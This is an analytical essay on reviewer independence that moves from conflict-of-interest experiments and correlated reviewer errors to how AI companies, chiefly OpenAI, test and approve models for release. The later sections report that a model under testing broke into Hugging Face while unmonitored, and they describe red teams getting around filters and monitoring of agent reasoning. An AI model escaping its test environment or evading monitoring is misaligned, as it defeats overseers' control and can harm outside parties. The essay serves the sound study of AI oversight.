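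The second experiment had a better benchmark, a valuation of $14 million for a company by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors. It put 112 people, recruited around two universities in Pittsburgh, into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of the company and an agent for each. All four read the same information. The agents advised their clients on the price, then privately gave the experimenters their own estimates of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the panel's. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

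The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. These effects add up to about $1 million, while the actual gap between the two groups' estimates was nearly $8 million.

Moore and colleagues also expected bias to grow with the money at stake and with the closeness of the tie, but neither prediction held up. Agents' private estimates did not differ significantly according to whether they received a fixed fee, received a share of the result, or hoped for more business from the client. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them, and some first chatted with them for a few minutes about things like home towns and hobbies. The gap between the two sides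 appeared again ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), but it was not significantly larger for agents who had chatted with their clients.

These results therefore support the subordination and acquaintance tests less than they may seem to, but they don't refute them either. Each experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, about nine in each, so it could easily have missed a real effect, and a chat about hobbies creates a much weaker tie than friendship. The experiments fit the participation and consultation tests much better, because every agent had first given partisan advice on the company's price and then failed to judge its value neutrally. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may only have wanted to be consistent with what they had said in public. But a reviewer who upholds her old decision to look consistent is no more useful than one who sincerely believes in it.

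A common objection to the claim that people can't correct themselves is that professionals risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations, which should motivate them more than a $3 bonus. Moore and colleagues answer that those penalties are distant and uncertain, while the client is close at hand. Penalties also can't deter a bias that people don't notice. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction", because professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The 2010 article applies the same point to Justice Scalia, who could have been sincere but still biased when he scoffed in his Cheney memorandum at the idea that a justice could be "bought so cheap".

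This is a good answer to anyone who relies on introspection, but it doesn't show that people can never do better. The audit partners in China corrected more errors when a successor was about to look at their work. If reviewers are more careful when they expect to be checked, an organisation could sometimes check the work of a reviewer with ties instead of excluding her.

Excluding a reviewer who has ties to the decision can add more error than it removes if the replacement has ties of her own or knows less. Li found that grant committees judged quality better when a member knew the applicant's work.

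### Separate reviewers miss different faults

A second reviewer can be useful even if nobody is biased, because everyone overlooks things. This argument also has three premises:

- Any reviewer misses some faults.
- A second reviewer helps only if the two miss different faults.
- Someone without ties to the first reviewer, or to the maker, is more likely to miss different faults.

Some simple probability shows how much depends on the overlap. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fault with probability p, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's miss says nothing about whether the other will miss the same fault, and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The chance that both miss a fault is:

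p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² is the chance that both miss it if their errors are unrelated. The rest is the extra chance that comes from making the same mistakes. It is the correlation multiplied by p(1 − p), which is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of faults, p² is 0.04 and p(1 − p) is 0.16:

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that both miss a fault | Faults the second reviewer catches, out of 20 that the first missed |
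|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 = 4% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.08 = 12% | 8 |
| 1 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 20% | 0 |

A weaker second reviewer can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20 per cent of faults and an outsider misses 40 per cent, but their errors are unrelated. Together they would miss 8 per cent (0.2 × 0.4). If the second reviewer were instead a colleague who also misses 20 per cent, but whose errors correlate with the first reviewer's at 0.5, the pair would miss 12 per cent.

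The weak point in the argument for independence rules is the claim that people without ties will miss different things. Some faults are harder to find than others, so reviewers who have never met and work separately will still tend to miss the same ones. Suppose half of all faults are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each reviewer misses the other half 40 per cent of the time. Each reviewer then misses 20 per cent of all faults. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 4 per cent of the faults. They actually both miss 8 per cent, a correlation of 0.25 that no rule about ties can remove.

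The best-known evidence that people working separately can still make the same mistakes comes from software. In N-version programming, which engineers proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once, so wrong versions will rarely outvote a correct one.

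In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran a million tests on each of 27 versions of one program, which programmers at two universities had written separately. According to a later analysis of the same experiment, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), the versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

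Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accused some critics of misdescribing their work. Ganssle notes on his embedded software blog that the study's conclusion came with many caveats and applied to the particular problem the programmers had solved. The conclusion also doesn't imply that extra versions are useless. According to a lecture slide from the University of Washington's *Probably not*, their benefit may be additive but not multiplicative.

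The study still gives engineers reason not to assume that ρ is zero, and they often can't measure it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption for software that has to be extremely reliable. Suppose two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 100 million runs, so an engineer would need several hundred million tests to see even a few joint failures. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that the question has become practical again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce, though AI models can share errors too.

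Reviewing differs from programming, but the Mayfield case shows the same problem. Kenneth Moses, the court's expert, repeated the FBI's mistake even though he didn't work for the bureau. Keeping the FBI's answer from him might have lowered ρ, but the two men's prints would have been just as similar.

This argument supports some of the four tests much more than others. A reviewer who took part in the decision brings the same assumptions to it a second time, so the participation test should lower ρ. Restricting what the makers tell the reviewer should also lower it. The subordination test helps mainly when fear of the same manager would make both people overlook the same fault. Choosing a reviewer with different training or a different method may be the most useful measure, but independence rules rarely require it.

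The argument also supports adding a second reviewer rather than excluding the first. If an insider and an outsider miss different faults, an organisation should use both when it can afford to.

### People may reject an interested reviewer's verdict

In *Leviathan* (1651), quoted in Vermeule's *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons against letting people judge their own disputes. First, people act for their own benefit and so make poor judges of their own cause. Second, even if one side would judge perfectly, both have an equal claim in fairness, so if one may be the judge, the other may be too. Hobbes adds that when an arbitrator stands to gain from one side's victory, "no man can be obliged to trust him".

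A modern version of this argument has the following premises:

- People have to live with verdicts that they can't check for themselves.
- They can't see into a reviewer's mind, so they have to go by visible ties.
- If a tie would bias most reviewers, people may reasonably reject the verdict, even if it happens to be correct.

In May 2017 President Donald Trump fired James Comey, the director of the FBI, and many people suspected that he wanted to stop an investigation into his ties to Russia. Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, pointed out that an innocent president might also want to end an investigation he knew to be baseless. *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* (2017), a post on the legal blog Take Care, accepts this but argues that the firing would still be wrong if that was the motive. It reasons that an official who believes he is innocent could be deluding himself, and that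 the power to stop an inquiry into oneself invites corruption. Even if he is innocent, ending the inquiry makes it nearly impossible to convince anyone who wasn't already on his side.

Daly, in *Administrative Law Values III*, describes independence as a structure that protects impartiality both in the public's eyes and in the minds of a tribunal's members. Daly cites the English case *Sussex Justices* (1924), in which magistrates convicted a motorcyclist of dangerous driving after a collision. Their clerk, who withdrew with them while they considered the verdict, belonged to the law firm that was suing the motorcyclist over the same accident. The magistrates swore that they had not consulted the clerk and that he had said nothing about the case. The High Court quashed the conviction anyway, because justice must also be seen to be done.

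Each premise has limits. Who did the work first matters much less if the people affected can repeat it, as engineers can repeat a colleague's calculation. A reader can also examine the reasons a reviewer gives, although noticing what a written explanation leaves out takes expertise.

The claim that people may reject a correct verdict is the easiest to abuse, since anyone who expects to lose has a reason to find fault with the judge. *When should a judge not be a judge*, an article in the English barristers' magazine *Counsel*, warns judges against withdrawing whenever a party objects, because parties could then keep objecting until they got a tribunal they liked. This is why the word "reasonably" is so important in rules like section 455, and why auditors judge independence by what an informed outsider would think, not by what a disappointed client thinks.

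Used that way, the argument holds despite KPMG's objection that appearances don't change the accounts. Glazer and Jaenicke quote an older American Accounting Association statement that the value of accounting information is realised through its use. Investors who don't believe an accurate report get no benefit from it. But this is an argument about trust, and an organisation whose reviewers appear independent has not shown that they find more faults.

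### Finding a fault and reporting it

Independence can make a reviewer worse at finding faults but better at reporting them. The economist Linda DeAngelo offered a way to compare these effects in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). She defined audit quality as the market-assessed probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Her measure of independence is the probability that the auditor will report a breach after discovering it.

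Here are some invented figures. An insider who knows the system well finds 80 per cent of the serious faults but reports only 60 per cent of those she finds, because she has to go on working with the people responsible. An outsider finds half of the faults and reports 95 per cent of them:

- Insider: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Outsider: 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475

The two scores are almost equal because the insider is 1.6 times as likely to find a fault, while the outsider is about 1.58 times as likely to report one she has found. Small changes would therefore decide which reviewer scores higher. If the organisation gave the outsider better access, so that she found 60 per cent of faults, her score would rise to 0.57. If it protected the insider from retaliation, and she reported 75 per cent of the faults she found, the insider's score would rise to 0.6.

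Using both reviewers is better still. If their results are unrelated, the probability that at least one of them reports a given fault is 1 − (0.52 × 0.525), or about 0.73. It might be even better to have the insider pass her findings to the outsider, who then decides what to report. That would raise the probability to 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76, but only if the insider hands over everything she finds, and an insider who is afraid to write a harsh report may also be afraid to put a fault in her notes.

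The calculation probably overstates how well the insider would do, because it treats finding and reporting as separate. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments gave slanted estimates even in private, when they had a reason to be accurate. An insider with the same bias might see a serious fault and sincerely conclude that it is minor, so her chance of finding it would be lower than her knowledge suggests. The reporting rate can also be far below 60 per cent, as it was among the auditors in Gujarat whom the plants had hired.

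DeAngelo's measure leaves out false alarms. An outsider who doesn't understand the system may report ten problems that aren't real, and the people who have to investigate them may stop reading her reports. The measure is therefore most useful for decisions in which a missed fault does much more harm than time spent on false alarms.

### Vermeule's case against the maxim

Vermeule makes the most ambitious argument against independence rules. He calls the maxim that no one should be judge in their own cause a "misleading half-truth". He sees it only as a reminder that impartiality is sometimes valuable, not even as a presumption with exceptions. His evidence is that American public law routinely lets people judge their own cause. Members of Congress set their own salaries, many state legislators draw the boundaries of their own districts, and Supreme Court justices decide for themselves whether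 to withdraw from a case.

In some of these cases nobody impartial is available. In *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), Justice Joseph Story had to decide whether the Supreme Court could overrule state courts on federal law. Critics objected that federal judges would be judging the limits of their own power. Story replied that some court had to make the final decision, and if the federal courts did not, the state courts would be judging the limits of their own power instead. Vermeule also borrows the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's argument that unless there is an endless chain of appeals, some institution will always have the last word on whether its own view is acceptable.

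In other cases an impartial body is possible, but politicians interfere with it. In 2011 Arizona's Republican governor and state senate removed the chair of the independent commission that drew the state's electoral districts, and the governor accused her of favouring the Democrats. The state's supreme court soon reinstated her, but Vermeule argues that even the threat of removal will influence such a commission.

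Vermeule thinks rule-makers have to weigh impartiality against other things even when someone impartial is available. The simplest is cost. At local tennis tournaments, players in the early rounds decide for themselves whether the ball was in, because organisers can't afford a referee for every court. Expertise is another. A trial judge who has heard all the evidence may think very badly of the defendant, but the law doesn't disqualify her for an opinion she formed by doing her job.

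Vermeule's third consideration is the autonomy of institutions, and his best example is congressional pay. At the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, James Madison called it "indecent" for legislators to draw on public money for their own benefit. But he also opposed letting the states pay them, since this would make them dependent on the states. Alexander Hamilton agreed that "those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." Of the four tests, the participation test counts against letting Congress set its own pay, and the subordination test counts against letting anyone else set it. The delegates chose to let Congress set its own pay, partly because they expected voters to punish greed.

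The last consideration is what Vermeule calls "energy". People with a stake in a matter have a reason to act, while an impartial body may do nothing. The Convention let presidents pardon traitors, although a delegate warned that the traitors might be the president's "own instruments". Hamilton defended this power by arguing that a quick offer of pardon can end a rebellion and that a legislature might take too long to assemble.

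Vermeule advises rule-makers to ask how much another precaution would add to those already in place, and to balance impartiality against other values instead of maximizing it, though he does not conclude that self-judging is harmless. He also advises them to consider safeguards other than removing the interested decision-maker. For example, each house of Congress may expel its own members, which would let a majority get rid of its opponents, so the Constitutional Convention required a two-thirds vote. Presidents can pardon their friends, but a pardon can't save a president from impeachment.

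### The best reply to Vermeule

He is right that reciting the maxim doesn't settle a question of institutional design. But most of his examples concern legislatures, presidents and supreme courts, which have no one above them, whereas a benefits plan usually has another employee who could hear an appeal. His arguments about unavoidable conflicts seldom apply there, and his arguments about autonomy apply less.

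The stronger reply is that a firm rule takes the choice away from people who are likely to misjudge it. Vermeule addresses people who design rules, and concedes that they will have to rely on "informed guesswork". In an ordinary organisation, the managers whose decision an outside reviewer would examine often decide whether to use one. They will tend to overestimate the drawbacks of outside review and underestimate their own bias, as the agents in the Pittsburgh experiments did. The SEC made much the same complaint about letting audit firms assess threats to their own independence.

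Goradia (2025) makes a related criticism in a defence of judicial review of government agencies. Vermeule and like-minded scholars are sceptical about judges' abilities, but Goradia thinks they should be equally sceptical about administrators and that they pay too little attention to how motives affect administrators' thinking.

Vermeule could answer that the people who write firm rules have interests too. At the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia, Benjamin Franklin worried that if the delegates recommended generous pay for senators, the public would accuse them of creating good jobs for themselves. But people who write a rule in advance usually don't know which decisions it will affect, so they have less to gain from bending it than a manager who is already deciding a particular appeal.

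His substitute protections also rely on independence more than he suggests. Impeachment works as a check on pardons because Congress, not the president, carries it out. A two-thirds vote protects a member from expulsion only if some of the legislators whose votes are needed don't share the majority's interest. In both cases, the interested party keeps the decision, but someone without the same interest can limit the damage.

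Tennis players who call their own lines best illustrate when self-judging is good enough. Each player calls the balls on her own side, so a cheat can expect her opponent to cheat back. Vermeule admits that this arrangement is fragile and self-serving calls increase late in the match, when there is less time to retaliate. Organisers pay for referees in the final rounds. An organisation could likewise reserve outside reviewers for its most serious decisions, much as safety engineers reserve the most independent assessors for the greatest hazards. Managers who want an exception for a serious decision should have to show that no suitable outsider is available, or that the loss of expertise would be worse than the risk of bias. Somebody else should decide whether they have shown this.

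## Evaluators and red-teamers who test their own company's AI systems

AI companies can learn what a new model can do before anyone else because their staff can test it during training. But these testers judge their colleagues' work for an employer that wants to release the model, and how independent they can be depends on their role.

In the table below, the decision under review is that a model is safe enough to release. The decision-makers are the executive who approves the launch and the staff who built the model and its safeguards.

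| In-house role | Participation test | Consultation test | Acquaintance test | Subordination test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who trained the model and writes its tests | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Separate evaluation team | Can pass if it did not help build the model or its safeguards | Can pass if its earlier results did not guide the training and it limits private contact with the trainers | Can pass if it leaves out close friends and recent teammates of the trainers | Passes in part if it has its own manager |
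| Internal red team | Can pass until it helps design a repair | Can pass on the same conditions as the evaluation team | Can pass on the same condition as the evaluation team | Passes in part if it has its own manager |
| Advisory group on release | Can pass if no member ran the training or built the safeguards | Can pass if the makers did not ask it for advice earlier | Hard to pass, because senior staff work together closely | Fails if the executive who decides on the release appoints its members |

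Suppose the researcher in the first row trains a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, then writes a test of whether it refuses. If he never thought of requests disguised as homework, they will probably be missing from both the training and the test, and the model could get a perfect score.

An evaluation team starts out more independent but can lose that independence by giving advice. If it tells the trainers that the model reveals too much about making toxins, and they retrain the model, the team will partly be judging its own advice when it later tests the final version. A red team has the same problem if it finds a way around a filter, suggests a fix and then tests it. In both cases, a colleague who gave no advice could run the final test.

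None of the four roles fully passes the subordination test. Giving evaluators and trainers different direct superiors would meet the subordination requirement of grade I2 in the car-safety standard, but not that of the stricter grade I3. Having the evaluators report directly to the chief executive doesn't make them more independent if the chief executive decides on the release.

### Who tests, reviews and decides at OpenAI

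OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three of them: biological and chemical work, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a "High" threshold and a "Critical" threshold for more dangerous levels of ability. These details apply only to OpenAI, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own safety frameworks and may divide the work differently.

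The review before a launch has up to five steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on the model and puts the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or tests by outsiders.
3. If the model has crossed one, OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm and how well the planned protections work.
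4. The group judges whether the protections are sufficient and makes a recommendation.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.

The framework does not require anyone in this process to be independent of the people who built the model. It doesn't specify which employees run the tests or write the reports, so a researcher could train a model, test it and write up the results without breaking its rules. OpenAI may well separate these jobs in practice.

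The framework mostly uses "independent" for outsiders, and it leaves OpenAI a lot of choice about when to involve them. If OpenAI decides that a launch warrants deeper testing of the model's abilities, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". The advisory group may also seek an independent expert's opinion. The framework is stricter about security controls, such as protection against model theft. For models at the High level, it requires third-party auditors to check these controls regularly.

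The chief executive or his designate also appoints the advisory group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which he can renew. An OpenAI spokesperson said the terms were meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Rotation may reduce familiarity, as it is meant to for audit partners. But an audit partner has to leave on schedule whatever the client thinks of her, while a group member who opposes a launch depends on the same executive for another term. Under the framework, he can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

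The group also approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how an AI system could contribute to severe harm. If an evaluator argued that a threat model left out an important kind of attack, the group's members would be reviewing their own work, like the surgeon who wrote the transplant criteria.

The framework does let other employees check the process. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for very sensitive information, and can report suspected violations. Many knowledgeable people can therefore look for mistakes, but they all work for OpenAI.

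OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under Californian and EU law. The document refers readers back to these decision-making rules and adds no test of whether in-house reviewers are independent. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and would involve outside organisations (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

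### The Safety and Security Committee

The board oversees the chief executive and has a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI Yeni Güvenlik Takımını Duyurdu*, the other members included the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and senior staff such as Aleksander Madry, who ran preparedness, and Lilian Weng, who ran safety.

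The committee's first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's own processes and safeguards. Altman was responsible for the company under review. Madry and Weng worked for him and ran teams whose work was part of those safeguards, so they failed the subordination and participation tests. The review needed people who knew how the safeguards worked, but they could have given evidence to the committee without joining it.

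CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns* reports that Altman had left the committee by September 2024, when OpenAI announced that it would become an independent oversight committee of the board. A committee of directors who don't work for the company can pass the participation test when it reviews a launch that executives approved. It also comes much closer to passing the subordination test, because the chief executive is not its members' boss.

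The Preparedness Framework gives the committee fairly broad formal powers. It can review decisions and require reports from the chief executive, and the board may reverse a decision. But the committee does not have to review every launch, and much of what it knows comes from the executives whose decisions it oversees. The framework does not require a record of private conversations between the committee and those executives, whereas the tax rules require one for some contacts between examiners and appeals officers. A chief executive who sits on the board should leave the room when it votes on reversing his decision.

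It is also unclear how freely directors would use this power. OpenAI's board removed Altman in late 2023, but he was soon back in charge and the company then overhauled the board, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. This might make directors hesitate to overrule him on a launch.

### When the evidence comes from the company's own staff

Some thresholds are hard for an outsider to judge because they depend on what happens inside the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. OpenAI could ask its researchers how much the model helps them or measure how much more work they finish, but in both cases the evidence comes from people whose job is to build these models.

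Researchers may overrate a tool they are proud of, which would make OpenAI more likely to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold. But they may also underrate it if crossing the threshold would disrupt their work. The High level requires tighter security, which most of them would probably accept, but the Critical level requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards.

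One sign of the Critical level is that developing a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Staff would have to decide what counts as a new generation, knowing that their answer could stop their own projects. Anonymous surveys could make it easier for them to contradict a manager, but wouldn't remove a researcher's own wish to keep working.

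In-house judgements sometimes go against the company's plans. OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model in August 2026 after finding that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that, after further tests, the company believed Astra met this threshold. OpenAI also states in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is a sensible precaution against bias, because an evaluator who wants a launch to go ahead then needs evidence that the model falls short of the threshold, not just a lack of evidence that it has crossed it.

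OpenAI's earlier judgement of an unreleased model had been too lenient. During testing in the summer of 2026, the model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. An outside evaluator might have made the same mistake, so this doesn't prove that the staff were biased. But the strict judgement on Astra came after the break-in had drawn attention to the danger, so it is weak evidence of how strict OpenAI's staff would be without a recent incident.

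### Shared managers and short deadlines

In July 2026, OpenAI reorganised its staff to integrate safety and research. WIRED reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously a vice-president of research and head of alignment (the work of making models follow human intentions), became vice-president of research and safety.

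The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risk of catastrophes. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Jain reported to Glaese under the July reorganisation.

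Putting safety staff close to researchers lets them raise a problem before the trainers have settled on a design, while a separate team may find out only when it is hard to change anything. But an executive responsible for both research and safety has to weigh an alarming test result against the progress of the research. OpenAI's answer leaves open whether the people who test for cyber risks work under a manager who also wants to improve the model's cyber skills. That matters more for independence than the dispute over the Preparedness team's name.

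Evaluators can also move into the development work they used to check. In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned Madry from head of preparedness to work on AI reasoning, although it told CNBC that he would still work on safety. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later left the role to work on healthcare applications of AI, which he described as a return to hands-on work. An evaluator who hopes to join a product team has a reason to stay on good terms with it, much like an auditor who wants a job with a client. Neither move at OpenAI shows that the company punished anyone for a harsh judgement.

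Deadlines can make a review worse even if nobody is biased. Chen wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI relies on automated tests to keep up with frequent releases, and adds slower investigations when the advisory group wants them. The framework sets no minimum time for a review, and the group is instructed to keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

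Suppose an evaluator sees a strange result two days before a launch and would need two weeks to explain it. If she asks for a delay, everyone will notice, and it might turn out that nothing was wrong. If she lets the launch go ahead and the result was a real warning, the harm may come months later, and people may not connect it with her. Even honest, competent staff who only had to judge whether the model is safe could find it hard to decide whether a result is worth stopping the launch for.

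OpenAI sometimes accepts delays. In August 2026 it paused one type of training for about two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Those pauses followed a public break-in, so they are weaker evidence of what happens when the only warning is an odd test result.

### Shares in the company

AI companies commonly pay employees partly in shares. None of the four tests covers this, though the condition about stakes in the old banking guidance would have covered it.

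ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had recently bought back nearly $7 billion of its shares at a valuation of $852 billion. A stock-market listing, which could come in 2027, might value the company at up to $1 trillion. An evaluator's shares worth $1 million at the lower valuation would be worth about $1.17 million at the higher one if the company issued no new shares in the meantime.

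This gives her a reason to want successful launches, though the effect of any one test result is probably small. If a delay reduced the company's value by 1 per cent, she would lose about $10,000 on paper. A disaster after the launch could cost her much more, so her shares also give her a reason to look for faults, but only those that would hurt the company. If criminals use the model to defraud strangers and nobody traces the fraud back to it, her shares may not lose any value.

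Banning evaluators from owning shares might therefore remove less bias than people expect. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments gave slanted estimates even without a stake in the result. But those experiments involved small sums, so they can't show what happens when someone has most of her savings in her employer's shares. A company could at least easily disclose how many shares its evaluators own.

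Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, left in October 2024. He said he left partly to be less biased, and he planned to work on AI policy at a nonprofit.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on teams concerned with safety and with making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI had allowed METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, to examine internal records of the attack. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI.

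Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. He believed the real reason was that he had been warning for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor the reasoning of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own).

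Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. CNBC (2026) reported that he and Korbak linked their dismissals to how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

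OpenAI disputes this. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and were not fired for raising safety concerns. They said an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three described in an open letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They did not describe the breach, saying OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They also said OpenAI was still committed to working with outside evaluators and was finalising contracts with them.

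Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator may pass on something the company considers secret, especially if the limits are vague. The company may then be quicker to dismiss him if he has also been a persistent critic. To find out whether this happened, someone would need to see the policy, the messages, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other employees.

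The real reason for the dismissals doesn't change the result of the subordination test, because the company whose work these employees assessed could dismiss them after its own investigation. Korbak said he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with the head of safety, to whom the leaders of OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks report. Even if OpenAI was right about all three, colleagues who don't know what the breach was have to guess which conversations with outsiders are safe.

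Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This second-hand account comes from someone in a dispute with the company and doesn't show how common the fear was. Still, if OpenAI had someone outside the managers' chain of command check the evidence, that person could confirm that there was a serious breach without publishing the details, and fewer employees would need to guess.

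The three addressed their letter to the board's members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. The committee seems better placed than the advisory group to investigate the dismissals, because the chief executive or his designate appoints the advisory group. The Preparedness Framework gives the committee no specific role in employment disputes, though the committee can require reports from the chief executive when it needs them for its oversight.

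### What in-house testers do better

In-house testers have access that outsiders often lack. The Preparedness Framework calls for tests that come close to what a determined attacker could get out of a model. This can require a version that almost never refuses a request, which has to be made by someone with access to the model. Insiders can also test a model before it is finished, when a serious fault may still be easy to fix.

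In-house testers can also test the finished product. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not verify how well its final safeguard configuration worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. An in-house team could have rerun its attacks as soon as colleagues changed a filter, but outsiders would still have had to trust its results.

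Insiders also have more power to get a fault fixed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced monitoring that samples every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed, and OpenAI made it compulsory for one type of training on its most capable models. An outside evaluator could have recommended this monitoring, but only OpenAI could install it and commit the extra computing.

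This advantage can be added to the invented example based on DeAngelo's measure, in which the insider had a 48 per cent chance of finding and reporting a serious fault and the outsider 47.5 per cent. Suppose the company fixes 80 per cent of the faults that insiders report, but only half of those that outsiders report:

- Insider: 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.38
- Outsider: 0.475 × 0.5 = 0.24

The insider now does much better. But if the outsider can publish her findings, and the embarrassment makes the company fix 90 per cent of them, the outsider's figure rises to 0.43. An insider usually can't pressure her employer this way without risking her job.

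The case for in-house testers is strongest early on, when the trainers want to know what is wrong with a model and can still change it. Honest findings help everyone at that stage and rarely threaten a launch date. The case is much weaker for the final judgement on whether to release the model, because by then a harsh finding harms the employer far more and the public cannot check a favourable one.

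## Ways to make in-house AI review more independent

In-house testers are least convincing when they judge whether their employer's model is ready for release. A company can't make its employees outsiders, but it can make their reviews more independent by changing who they report to, what they know about the model they are testing, and whose models they test. It can also have AI models do some of the grading, though this creates a new kind of self-review threat.

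### Internal audit

An evaluation team tests a model. An internal audit unit checks whether the company's testing, security and decision-making work as they should, and it reports to the board instead of to the executives who run them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) made an early case for such units at AI companies. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, turned the idea into a set of practical choices. In their version, a chief audit executive draws up a plan for the board to approve, and the auditors can work at three levels:

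| Level | What the auditors check | How long the findings stay useful | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect what the model really does, and whether filters hold up under attack | Shortest, because new attacks keep appearing | High, and may delay a release |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and protection against theft work in practice | Longer | Medium |
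| Governance | Who can approve or override a launch, and whether the company follows its safety framework | Longest | Low |

Audits of governance can find faults that no test of a model would reveal. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model gives useful help with making toxins, and a manager leaves this out of the summary for the executive who approves the launch. An auditor could find the omission by comparing the summary with the evaluator's notes. But these audits can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had written policies on security risks but left known software flaws unrepaired until attackers used them in 2017.

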